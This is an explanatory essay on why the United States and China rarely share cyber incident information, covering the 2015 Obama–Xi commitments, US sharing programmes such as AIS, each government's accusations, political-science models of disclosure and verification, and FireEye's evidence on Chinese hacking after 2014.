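# Why the United States and China rarely share cyber incident information, and whether AI incidents will be different

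## What the 2015 agreement promised and how incident information normally moves

The United States and China accuse each other of hacking but tell each other very little about the intrusions they find. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced cyber commitments, the 2015 agreement, that might have changed this. Each government promised to answer the other's requests about malicious cyber activity and not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. The ministerial dialogue that accompanied these promises lapsed within a few years. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on another channel, for incidents involving artificial intelligence, so it again matters in practice why the earlier arrangement produced so little information sharing. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what there is to share and how much governments share with anyone.

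### Four kinds of information

"Cyber incident information" is a loose term for four different things, which one invented case can illustrate. Security staff at an electricity company find an unfamiliar file on a server. They compute the file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that other companies can search for on their own machines, and note the address of an outside server to which the file has been sending data. The fingerprint and the address are *indicators*, technical traces of an intrusion. The staff then work out that the intruders got in through an unpatched *vulnerability*, a flaw in the company's remote-access software that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The outside server is in another country, so the police send their colleagues there a *request for help with an investigation*, asking them to preserve the server's records and find out who rented it. Meanwhile,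 a government agency calls other electricity companies with a *warning* that somebody is breaking into firms like theirs, which is useful even if the agency doesn't know who the intruders are.

No single organisation holds all of this information. Companies usually see the traces first, because they own the networks, and the security firms they hire see traces from many victims. Software makers, independent researchers and intelligence services all look for vulnerabilities, and intelligence services sometimes keep one secret in order to use it. A computer emergency response team (CERT), the technical body that handles incidents for a country or an organisation, collects reports from victims and sends out warnings. Police hold the evidence in their own cases.

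Intelligence services get some indicators by watching the hackers, and these are harder to share. If a service passes on the address of a hostile server, the hackers may work out how it learned the address, and the service then loses that source or method. In practice, police and intelligence roles overlap. The FBI is both a police force and an intelligence service, and its cyber division draws indicators from both investigations and intelligence, according to the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the US intelligence community's inspector general (IC OIG) compiled with the internal watchdogs of six departments.

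### How it moves among friends

Inside the United States, this information travels through a disorganized set of channels, most of them voluntary. The nearest thing to a national system is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run free of charge since 2016. The Congressional Research Service report *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that a member signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its own security equipment. CISA's server then automatically sends new indicators to the member's server, and the member can send its own indicators back.

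AIS carries only unclassified material, and the intelligence agencies have had a separate top-secret system since 2017. The Energy Department gathers indicators from devices at the edges of energy companies' networks, the Treasury runs a feed for banks, and the military's Cyber Command exchanges information with private firms. The FBI sends notices to industry and briefs companies in person, and much information still moves by email. Companies also share with one another through sector groups, known as information sharing and analysis centres, and other associations such as the Cyber Threat Alliance.

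Much of this sharing relies on a US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in December 2015, three months after the agreement with China. The law protects companies that share indicators from lawsuits and antitrust liability, and exempts the information they share from public-disclosure laws, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It doesn't require anyone to share. A separate 2022 law requires certain companies to report incidents and ransom payments, but these reports go one way, to the government, after the damage has occurred.

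Allies use some of the same channels. CISA lists foreign partners among the members of AIS. Agencies from several countries also issue joint public advisories that describe an intrusion campaign, list its indicators and tell defenders what to fix. The American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies issued one in May 2023 on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state. National CERTs also contact each other directly. If the Japanese team sees a machine on a German network sending malicious mail, it tells the German team, which finds the owner and gets the machine cleaned.

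### How well it works among friends

AIS is the easiest of these channels to measure, because the sharing law required inspectors general to report on it every two years. In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) found that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators dropped by 93%. The main reason, quoted in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, was that "a key Federal agency", which the inspector general did not name, had stopped contributing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data out of its own system. Its departure reduced the federal part of AIS from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. CISA had also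 stopped promoting the programme in May 2022. The inspector general tried repeatedly to interview CISA's senior managers about its outreach, without success.

A year later, the numbers on at least one side of the table looked better. The counts come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), and the indicators include some defensive measures, such as techniques for blocking an attack.

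| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and put more than 4 million items into each of the two main collections. Its items made up 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without them, the 2024 total would have been little more than 2 million at best. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their opinion of AIS. Ten replied, all of them private organisations, and they found it useful.

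AIS is only one channel, and members who leave it may be getting what they need elsewhere. CISA has made roughly this argument in explaining why the programme had to change. It said that commercial products now meet most organisations' needs, and that defenders overwhelmed with data want context more than volume. The Treasury's security centre got its indicators through a commercial aggregator instead of AIS. The joint review by IC OIG also concluded that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024.

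The same review, though, lists complaints that a better channel would not fix. Federal agencies were still reluctant to put information into the collection that companies can read. The Commerce and Justice Departments could not move indicators from classified systems to unclassified ones where they might be used. The Treasury's security centre received some of CISA's information weeks or months after the attackers had been active, and reports that other agencies declassified for the Treasury often arrived without context. Some companies believed that cooperating with law enforcement would get them into trouble with regulators. All of these organisations operate under one government, the law protects them when they share, and none of them suspects the recipient of carrying out the attack. US–China sharing falls short of free exchange, but so does sharing between the Treasury and CISA, which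 is the fairer comparison.

There is less evidence about allies. DHS OIG divides AIS members into federal and non-federal, which puts foreign partners in the same group as American companies and state governments, so its figures don't show how much those partners send or receive.

The system's legal basis has become shaky. The sharing law's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived the law until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and then extended it to the end of September in an omnibus bill of 3 February (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). The next stopgap bill moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). At the start of November, the House's version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year renewal,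 but the Senate's did not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will accept a long renewal of the information-sharing law only if it comes with a ban on government pressure over speech on social media, an issue that has little to do with cyber security. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing so far. He thought the uncertainty might have put off newcomers, and he had noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he blamed on lost staff and money. AIS was still running in May 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described it. CISA had told its inspector general that it had no near-term plan to close the programme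 even if the law expired, but that it would weigh whether AIS was worth its cost of about $1 million a month.

### What the two presidents agreed

The 2015 agreement grew out of a dispute over hacking. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army for hacking American companies. In June 2015 Washington disclosed that intruders, whom officials suspected of working for China, had taken the personnel records of millions of federal employees. As Xi's state visit approached, the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records that on 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop".

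The public text of the 2015 agreement is four paragraphs in a White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), between the passages on military relations and counterterrorism. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same cyber terms, almost word for word, in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The two governments published no treaty, and nearly three weeks later Conventus Law (2015) noted that no more detailed documents had appeared. The exact wording of the four paragraphs matters because they are the only public text.

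**Requests for help.** The governments agreed that "timely responses should be provided to requests for information and assistance" about malicious cyber activities, but set no deadline. They also agreed to cooperate when the other side asked them to investigate a cybercrime, collect electronic evidence or stop malicious activity coming from their territory, but only "in a manner consistent with their respective national laws and relevant international obligations". Such provisos are common in agreements between police forces, and they leave governments broad room to refuse. A government that treats a server's records as a state secret, or whose law forbids giving data to foreign police, can refuse a request without breaking its promise. Each side also agreed to report on the progress of its investigations "as appropriate", which in practice lets the investigating side decide what is appropriate.

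On commercial espionage, the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets, private business files or other intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to firms or industries. This is the firmest sentence in the agreement, using "will" where the sentence on responses uses "should", but whether a theft breaks the promise still depends on what the government knew and intended. A government accused of a theft can reply that it did not know what a contractor was doing, or that it wanted the files for its armed forces. Plans for an aircraft engine would interest an air force and an airliner manufacturer equally, and the wording leaves unclear which purpose counts when a state has both.

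The two sides agreed to make a "common effort" to promote norms of state behaviour in cyberspace and to set up a group of senior experts to discuss them. They also welcomed a July 2015 report by a United Nations group of governmental experts. One of the report's voluntary norms encourages states to support the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and to share what they know about remedies. The agreement itself doesn't address vulnerabilities more directly than this.

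The 2015 agreement called for a "high-level joint dialogue mechanism" that would meet before the end of the year and twice a year after that. The US Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General would chair it for the American side, with the FBI and the intelligence community taking part. China would send an official of ministerial rank, along with representatives of the Ministry of Public Security (the police), the Ministry of State Security (the main civilian intelligence service), the Ministry of Justice and the internet regulator. They would review the "timeliness and quality" of each side's answers to the other's requests. The agreement also provided for a hotline with an equally narrow purpose, "the escalation of issues" that might come up while one side was answering a request. Officials could presumably have used it to report a sudden emergency, but the agreement did not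 call for this.

### What they left out

The agreement dealt with only one of the four kinds of incident information, by giving each government a way to ask the other for help with an investigation. These requests would include some indicators, since an American official asking about a server in Shanghai has to give its address. But Obama and Xi set up nothing like AIS, and neither promised to tell the other about newly found flaws in software that both countries used. The agreement also did not require warnings, so Chinese analysts who saw a criminal gang preparing to attack American hospitals would not have been obliged to tell the United States.

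The agreement also had no means of verification. The dialogue would review how well each side responded to the other's requests, but no inspector, outside body or agreed standard of proof would establish whether the theft had stopped. Each government would have to judge that from its own intelligence. The law firm Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* pointed out that Washington might not always want to document its proof against China, for fear of compromising sensitive intelligence. An accuser that withholds its proof has to ask others to trust it, which makes the accusation easy to deny. The firm added that the United States could still act against Chinese companies that had already gained from stolen information, so the threat of sanctions remained. Accounts differ on what Chinese hackers did next.

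Finally, the agreement did not cover national-security espionage. The theft of the personnel records had angered Washington as much as anything, but the agreement would not have forbidden it, because a government's files on its own employees are a normal target for foreign spies. Neither side wanted to give up that kind of spying. This made the dialogue awkward from the start, since many of the intrusions that Washington most wanted explained were ones Beijing had never promised to stop. If the Ministry of State Security was behind one of them, the American request for information would go to a body that included that ministry.

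## Three explanations for the lack of sharing

Washington's explanation centers on the Ministry of State Security, which is both a partner in the dialogue and a suspect in the hacking. American officials say that China broke its 2015 promise, so it would be foolish to give information to the people who are breaking in. Chinese officials reply that the United States hacks more than anyone else and accuses China without evidence. Several political scientists offer a third explanation, that two rivals could both act in good faith and still keep most of what they know to themselves.

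### Washington's case

The American case has changed little since December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking firms that store and manage other companies' data. Rod Rosenstein, then the deputy attorney general, quoted the 2015 promise and said the alleged thefts violated it (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). He said the two men had worked with the Ministry of State Security and that, based on the evidence, China "may not intend to live up to its promises". SecurityWeek reported that Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's foreign secretary, likewise said China had gone against its commitments to Britain and the G20.

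Rosenstein also tried to show that the thefts were meant to help companies, since only such thefts would breach the agreement. Many of the alleged victims worked in industries that the Chinese government had chosen to promote in its "Made in China 2025" plan. That is decent evidence of a commercial motive, although some of those industries also supply armed forces. He noted that more than 90% of the department's economic-espionage cases over seven years involved China. This is weaker evidence, because the figure partly reflects which cases prosecutors chose to bring.

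When China broke its promise on commercial espionage, the United States lost more than the stolen files. Burke (2021) notes in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that Xi was the first Chinese leader to accept the American distinction between commercial and national-security espionage, and that the G20 adopted almost the same wording two months later. Burke also suggests that Chinese leaders may count the theft of technology with military uses as national-security espionage, and so may not think they broke their promise.

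American officials have not softened their stance since. The intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, called China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to American government, private and infrastructure networks. The 2026 assessment kept that ranking for critical infrastructure, according to WaterISAC's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Highlights an Increasingly Complex Geopolitical Security Environment*. On 26 August 2026 the NSA (2026), America's electronic-spying agency, joined the FBI and a military cyber force in publicly warning about a Chinese hacking group known as QTFY. Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure* cites the Justice Department as saying that the group's paying clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army.

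None of this fully explains the lack of sharing. Rosenstein proposed more prosecutions, closer screening of Chinese investment and better protection for telecommunications networks, but he didn't mention requests for help or warnings. The explanation also depends on who would receive the information. If the Ministry of State Security pays hackers, an American warning about an unpatched flaw could reach people who want to exploit it, and they could learn from an American question about a server that someone has noticed it. This worry is sensible, but it needs evidence about what China does with the information it receives, because a government that breaks one promise may still keep others.

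Even with that evidence, Washington's explanation would account only for why the United States withholds information from China, not for why China withholds information from the United States.

### Beijing's case

Beijing responded to the QTFY announcement the next day. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026* (2026), Lin said that the announcement lacked evidence and called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire" and "eavesdropping empire". His most relevant complaint for information sharing was that China had exposed an NSA attack on the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and the United States "has never made a response on this issue". But the 2015 promise of timely responses covered requests, not public accusations, and Lin did not say that China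 had sent a request.

Chinese officials have made this argument repeatedly. In March 2025, after the United States indicted 12 Chinese nationals, Lin pointed to two American attacks on Chinese high-tech companies that a Chinese cybersecurity agency had exposed the previous December, according to Beijing Review's *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025). That August, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited a Chinese industry association's report that American hackers had attacked China through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands, according to CGTN's *Spokesperson* (2025).

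Chinese officials also object when the United States involves other countries in its accusations. Mo's *China rejects cyberattack allegations by US and allies* (2025) reports that, after 13 governments issued a joint advisory, Guo complained that the United States was "dragging in a handful of countries" to slander China. When the United States and Paraguay said they had found hackers linked to China in Paraguayan government systems, Lin urged other countries not to become America's "geopolitical tools", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026).

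*China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a report by China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center of more than 270,000 attacks from overseas on the information systems of the 2025 Asian Winter Games. The Chinese security company 360 says it helped trace the attacks and found clues pointing to an NSA hacking unit. The number means little without a definition of an attack, since a single automated scan can count as one. The claim about the NSA is more serious, but the article does not describe the clues.

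Beijing's claims about American hacking are solid, because the best evidence comes from the NSA's own files, which the contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Lin's claim that the United States is the *largest* hacker is much harder to establish, since both governments hide most of what they do. Beijing's complaint about missing evidence is partly right. American prosecutors publish long and specific allegations, but they often leave out how the government knows, as do Chinese statements.

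The complaint about unequal treatment extends to companies. At the August press conference, Lin accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security to go after foreign enterprises". He was talking about equipment in the American electric grid, but Chinese security firms that international security bodies have excluded could make the same complaint.

The strongest version of Beijing's case is that cooperation with the United States only runs one way. A Chinese official who gives a server's records to the FBI may later read them in an indictment, while the United States doesn't answer China's questions about the NSA. Lin proposed "equal-footed dialogue and consultation". He didn't explain why China should withhold a warning about an ordinary criminal gang, even though such a warning would incriminate nobody in either government.

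The two governments describe the danger in the same terms. American intelligence agencies accuse China of working to "preposition access" in critical infrastructure for use in a crisis, and Lin accuses the NSA of "pre-positioning" the means to disrupt China's infrastructure. The similar language raises the question of whether two governments in this position would share much even if both kept their promises, though it doesn't prove that they behave the same way.

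### Why honest rivals would still withhold

An honest government with proof that another country has broken a rule wants to publish it, because other countries might then help to stop the violation. But the proof may show how the government got it. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a *disclosure dilemma*. They call the political gain from proving somebody's guilt, or one's own innocence, an "incrimination benefit". An "adaptation cost" is the harm that follows when others learn the secret and change their behaviour. The government faces a dilemma only when both are substantial, and it shares when the benefit is greater.

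The Cuban missile crisis illustrates both the benefit and the risk of disclosing intelligence. In 1962 the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won a great deal of diplomatic support. A CIA memorandum the next year complained that, because so much detail had been released, "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, by contrast, US officials kept secret clear signs that Pakistan was lying about a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though they recognised that publicity would help to stop it.

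Intelligence agencies can remove the sensitive parts and publish only the conclusion, which intelligence officers call scrubbing, but Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why this often fails. Investigators may need the details that an agency removes, and without them an interested party is asking everyone to take its word. This explains much of the quarrel over evidence, in which both governments could be sincere.

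Carnegie and Carson's preferred solution is an international organisation that can examine the evidence in private and publish only its verdict, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. No such body handles hacking between the United States and China, and one that did would have trouble keeping the evidence secret. An official at one organisation told them that members expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The official still thought the arrangement was worthwhile because it kept the secrets from everyone else. But the United States and China would each mainly want to keep their secrets from the other.

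The theory is about evidence of broken rules, so it fits an American request about a server that the Chinese state may be using, since such a request is close to an accusation. It fits a warning about a criminal gang less well, because the warning incriminates neither government and its benefit is the damage it prevents, although the government that shares it can still lose a source.

Hacking makes the problem worse because states get the best information by breaking into each other's networks. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that a state that wants the option of disabling a network in wartime has to break in during peacetime, to study the system and tailor its tools. States also break into foreign networks for defence, to see what the hackers there are planning. Whoever discovers an intruder can't easily tell which purpose the intrusion serves, and the same access might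 serve either. The *cybersecurity dilemma* is that each side's precautions therefore look to the other like preparations for an attack.

Buchanan describes a case from the Snowden files in which the NSA's defenders asked the agency's own hackers to help them learn more about a group of Chinese hackers. The agency's hackers broke into five of the computers the group worked from. They found information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, and the source code of new hacking tools. American defenders could use this to block the next intrusion.

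If Washington gave Beijing some of those indicators to ask for help, China might ask how the Americans got them. The honest answer would be that the NSA had been inside Chinese computers for defensive reasons, which a Chinese official would take as a confession. The hackers would also change their tools. As Michael Daniel said when he was the White House cyber coordinator, "If you know much about it, [cyber is] very easy to defend against".

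Buchanan's evidence comes from American leaks, so it reveals much less about China's habits. He suspects other countries rely on such break-ins more than the United States does, because they can't collect as much by tapping the internet's main cables and switches. If that is right, some Chinese intrusions into American networks may also be defensive, though American power companies would be hard to convince.

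Inspection is the usual remedy for this sort of mistrust. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why rivals fail to agree. A state can allow inspections, and if inspectors are sure to notice cheating, the two sides don't have to trust each other. This challenges Washington's explanation, which treats China's record of cheating as sufficient reason for the lack of sharing. Coe and Vaynman see a different problem with inspection, which is that inspectors also see things other than cheating.

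In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon and another watches it. The first state will keep a deal not to build if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that monitoring catches the work in a given period, and λ is the chance that the weapon is finished in that period. S is the extra value the deal creates, which the cheater stands to lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under the punishment for cheating, k is what the attempt costs, and δ, a number below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit. Better monitoring raises the expected penalty, so there is a lowest value of τ that deters cheating, τ_min.

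There is also a ceiling. Each increase in openness shows the watching state more of the other's bases, weaknesses and plans. Beyond some level, τ_max, the watching state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If ordinary spying already reaches τ_min, the two states can make a deal without opening anything. Otherwise they need

τ_min ≤ τ_max

This is the model's core condition, and the tension behind it is the *transparency–security trade-off*. If deterring cheating requires a 60% chance of detection, but anything above 40% leaves the inspected state exposed (both figures are invented), no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

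Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because its leaders believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, where checking compliance would have required inspectors.

Hacking looks more like the armies than the warships. Coe and Vaynman mention it only in passing, saying that cyber weapons should be harder to limit because they aren't large physical objects that can be easily distinguished from civilian ones. The 2015 agreement is also hard to verify because the same ministry may do both the spying it banned and the spying it did not ban. To prove that its hackers had stolen no trade secrets, China would have to show what they had been doing instead, which the NSA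 could not do either.

The model also implies that the trade-off is worse for a closed state, because its facilities hold more secrets that it wants to hide from its enemies and its own people. China should therefore be more reluctant than the United States to answer questions, and as with Iraq, that reluctance is poor evidence of guilt. However, the model covers agreements to limit weapons, and a simple warning requires no inspectors, so the decision to send one has to be analyzed separately.

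### A warning about a shared flaw

In a hypothetical case, a government learns from a source inside a criminal gang that the gang has found a flaw in software that runs power stations at home and in a rival country. The software's maker needs two weeks to fix it. The gang's servers are in the rival country, whose police could shut them down if they knew about them. The government has to decide whether to warn the rival today.

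A warning would save the government $50 million in expected damage at home. It would carry a 20% risk of exposing a source worth $100 million, an expected loss of $20 million. It would also add a 10% risk that the rival's hackers use the flaw before the fix arrives, which would cost $400 million, an expected loss of $40 million. The expected losses total $60 million, more than the $50 million benefit, so the government keeps quiet.

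The rival might have saved $50 million too, in which case the total benefit to the two countries would exceed the first government's costs. But the first government doesn't count the rival's savings as a benefit to itself unless it expects useful warnings in return.

Changing one circumstance at a time shows what would alter the decision. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Damage avoided | Expected loss of the source | Expected loss if the rival uses the flaw | Net |
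|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 20% × 100 = 20 | 10% × 400 = 40 | −10 |
| The fix takes three days | 50 | 20 | 3% × 400 = 12 | +18 |
| A company engineer found the flaw, so there is no source to lose | 50 | 0 | 40 | +10 |
| The rival's police can stop more of the gang's attacks | 80 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| The government waits until the fix is out | 25 | 20 | 0 | +5 |

In the starting case, the government is 90% sure that its rival will not misuse the warning, but it would have to be more than 92.5% sure for sharing to make sense, so it says nothing. It needs this much trust because a mistake does eight times as much harm as a warning prevents. A faster fix changes the decision even if the rival is no more trustworthy.

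The last row, in which the government waits two weeks before warning its rival, may be the most realistic. The delay halves the benefit because the gang can attack in the meantime, but it removes the danger that the rival will use the flaw. In the starting case, waiting is better than either warning immediately or never warning at all. So even a government that wants to share may do it late, when the information is less useful.

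### What each explanation predicts

If Washington is right, sharing should have begun in late 2015, just after China made its promise, and stopped once American agencies concluded that China was cheating again. Rosenstein's speech shows they had concluded this by December 2018. Better relations in 2026 would not be enough to restart sharing. American officials would share again only when the hacking fell, and the QTFY warning suggests they don't think it has. If they shared sensitive information anyway, while still making such accusations, something other than China's conduct must have been holding them back.

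If Beijing is right, sharing should depend on how Washington behaves. The two countries should have shared information when American officials treated China as an equal and raised their complaints in private, and stopped after public indictments and joint advisories. But the 2014 indictment of Chinese officers did not stop Xi from agreeing to the cyber commitments the next year. Beijing's explanation also predicts that sharing will return in 2026 if the accusations die down and China's questions about the NSA get answers. The signs are mixed. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* notes that this year's assessment does not mention Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, the names for China's best-known intrusions into American infrastructure and telephone networks. The omission may be tactful. But the QTFY announcement in August was as public as any before it. Lin denounced it at a press conference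 where he also said that the two governments were in touch about meetings between their leaders this year.

The structural explanation implies that the two countries shared very little sensitive information even in the friendly months after September 2015, so there should be no abrupt stop in sharing afterward. They should have shared less sensitive information then and kept sharing it when relations were bad. This would include flaws that are already public, reports of infected machines from one CERT to another, and warnings about criminals whom neither government protects.

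On this account, agreements don't depend on friendship, either. A War on the Rocks analysis of past arms control finds that rivals have reached agreements in both tense and calmer periods. Vaynman's recent book, according to the summary with New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can create opportunities for arms control. The two governments could therefore set up a new channel in 2026 quite easily and then send little through it. Warmer relations might produce a few more warnings, since each side would worry less about misuse. A large increase should come only if something makes sharing less risky, such as faster fixes or a way to pass on a warning without exposing its source.

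The three explanations differ most in what they predict for two periods. The first is the year after the agreement, before American officials publicly accused China of breaking it. Both governments' explanations allow for substantial sharing in that year, including of information from intelligence sources, but the structural explanation does not. The second period is the worst years afterwards, when a general breakdown of trust should have stopped even the CERTs' routine messages about infected machines. If those messages continued even though the ministers had stopped meeting, the structural explanation fits the pattern better than either government's grievances do.

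## Did the 2015 agreement change Chinese hacking?

Washington's explanation assumes that China kept its 2015 promise for a while and then broke it. If Chinese hacking never fell, American officials had no more reason to trust China with information in 2016 than in 2014. If it fell for reasons unrelated to the promise, they had more reason to trust China, but that reason could disappear at any time.

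### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed the activity of 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, from early 2013 to mid-2016. It found 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote break-ins, of which 182 were at American organisations and 80 were at organisations in 25 other countries.

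FireEye also charted how many compromises were active each month. The number was 60 in February 2013 (Segal and Laskai, *A New Old Threat*, Council on Foreign Relations, late 2018) and more than 70 in April 2014 (FCW, *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*, 2016). After the agreement, it was about ten a month (Softpedia, *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low*, 2016), and in May 2016 it was fewer than five (FCW). The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

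"Active" must mean that hackers were inside the network during that month, not that they first broke in then, because four months with 70 new break-ins each would exceed the total of 262. A long intrusion is therefore counted in every month it lasted, so the fall could mean that hackers broke in less often or that companies removed them sooner.

The last months of the chart are also the least reliable. Victims often take months to notice an intruder, and FireEye published in June 2016, so it would have missed any break-ins from that spring that were still undiscovered. Those missing cases can't explain a decline that started two years earlier, but they may make the final numbers look too low.

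FireEye relied on what its investigators found when victims called them in, on the networks it monitored for clients and on data from its security products. One of its managers told Congress's China commission that the company had 3,100 customers in 67 countries (Weedon (2015), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). But its count leaves out victims it had no data from and hackers good enough to go unnoticed. Client data are better for measuring a trend than a total, because missed intrusions matter less if the share missed stays the same from year to year. If Chinese hackers became stealthier over those three years, though, FireEye missed a larger share of their intrusions, and the trend is wrong too.

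FireEye also didn't count commercial espionage separately. Its count included break-ins at public bodies as well as companies, even if it saw no data taken. Laura Galante, its director of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was difficult to know whether intruders worked for a state and whether their motives were economic. She was more certain about the volume of theft, saying, "What we aren't seeing is data theft at such a volume as before."

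FireEye reported that hackers broke into an American technology company and, between August 2015 and March 2016, collected data about navigation software and packaged it, probably to send it out. FireEye concluded that nobody could reliably tell whether such cases were military or commercial spying without seeing who ended up using the data.

Some hacking of companies continued after the agreement. FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye saw no theft. A FireEye analyst told FCW that the company had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. Comparing that figure with the 13 overstates the decline, because the 13 exclude groups that were active in Russia and the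 rest of Asia.

Few people in Washington seem to have noticed the decline as it happened. A week after the agreement, Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that "there has never been any cost to the Chinese for espionage" and expected the spying to continue unless the United States imposed sanctions (Lemos, 2015, *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes*). Two weeks later, security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms. That December, Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* reported that America's counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, had said there was "no indication" from the private sector that anything had changed. By then, FireEye's numbers had been falling for well over a year.

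Opinion shifted only in June 2016. Sanger's *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's conclusions, and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise. In the first months after the agreement, officials deciding what information to share with China were therefore working from reports that the hacking had not declined, even if it had.

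### Why it fell

The 2015 agreement can't have started a decline that began in mid-2014. At most, it deepened the decline or made it last longer.

The American indictments fit the dates much better. The United States charged the five army officers on 19 May 2014, a month after FireEye counted more than 70 active compromises, and the numbers then began to fall. FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken the charges much more seriously than American sceptics did. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, since Obama signed the order allowing them in April 2015 and the press reported preparations to use it that August. But the threat fits the dip before Xi's visit, and it probably produced the agreement. Dmitri Alperovitch, who ran the security company CrowdStrike, thought the threat made China negotiate, while James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies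 gave the indictments some of the credit (Wiseman and Dilanian, 2015, *US-China agreement on hackers marks progress on cybertheft issue*).

Still, this is one coincidence of dates, and American prosecutors have charged many more Chinese hackers since then without a similar decline. The decline FireEye reported also combined victims in the United States and 25 other countries, and an American indictment gave Chinese hackers no obvious reason to leave Italian or Swiss companies alone.

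Xi's reforms could explain a fall in Chinese hacking against many countries at once. His anti-corruption campaign, under way by early 2013, went after officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends. An army hacker stealing designs for a friendly company would be an obvious target. In February 2014 Xi put himself in charge of a new leading group on internet security. On the last day of 2015 he moved the army's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force, which was meant to prepare for war. That reorganisation came too late to start the decline, but units may have changed their work in advance.

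FireEye found that the groups' behaviour changed unevenly, which is evidence against a single order from the top. One group kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States until June 2016, using the same tools. Another seems to have stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 but compromised organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. It also kept breaking into American servers, presumably to use them for attacks elsewhere. FireEye doubted that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups to the same degree. Some were military units, and others may have been contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals.

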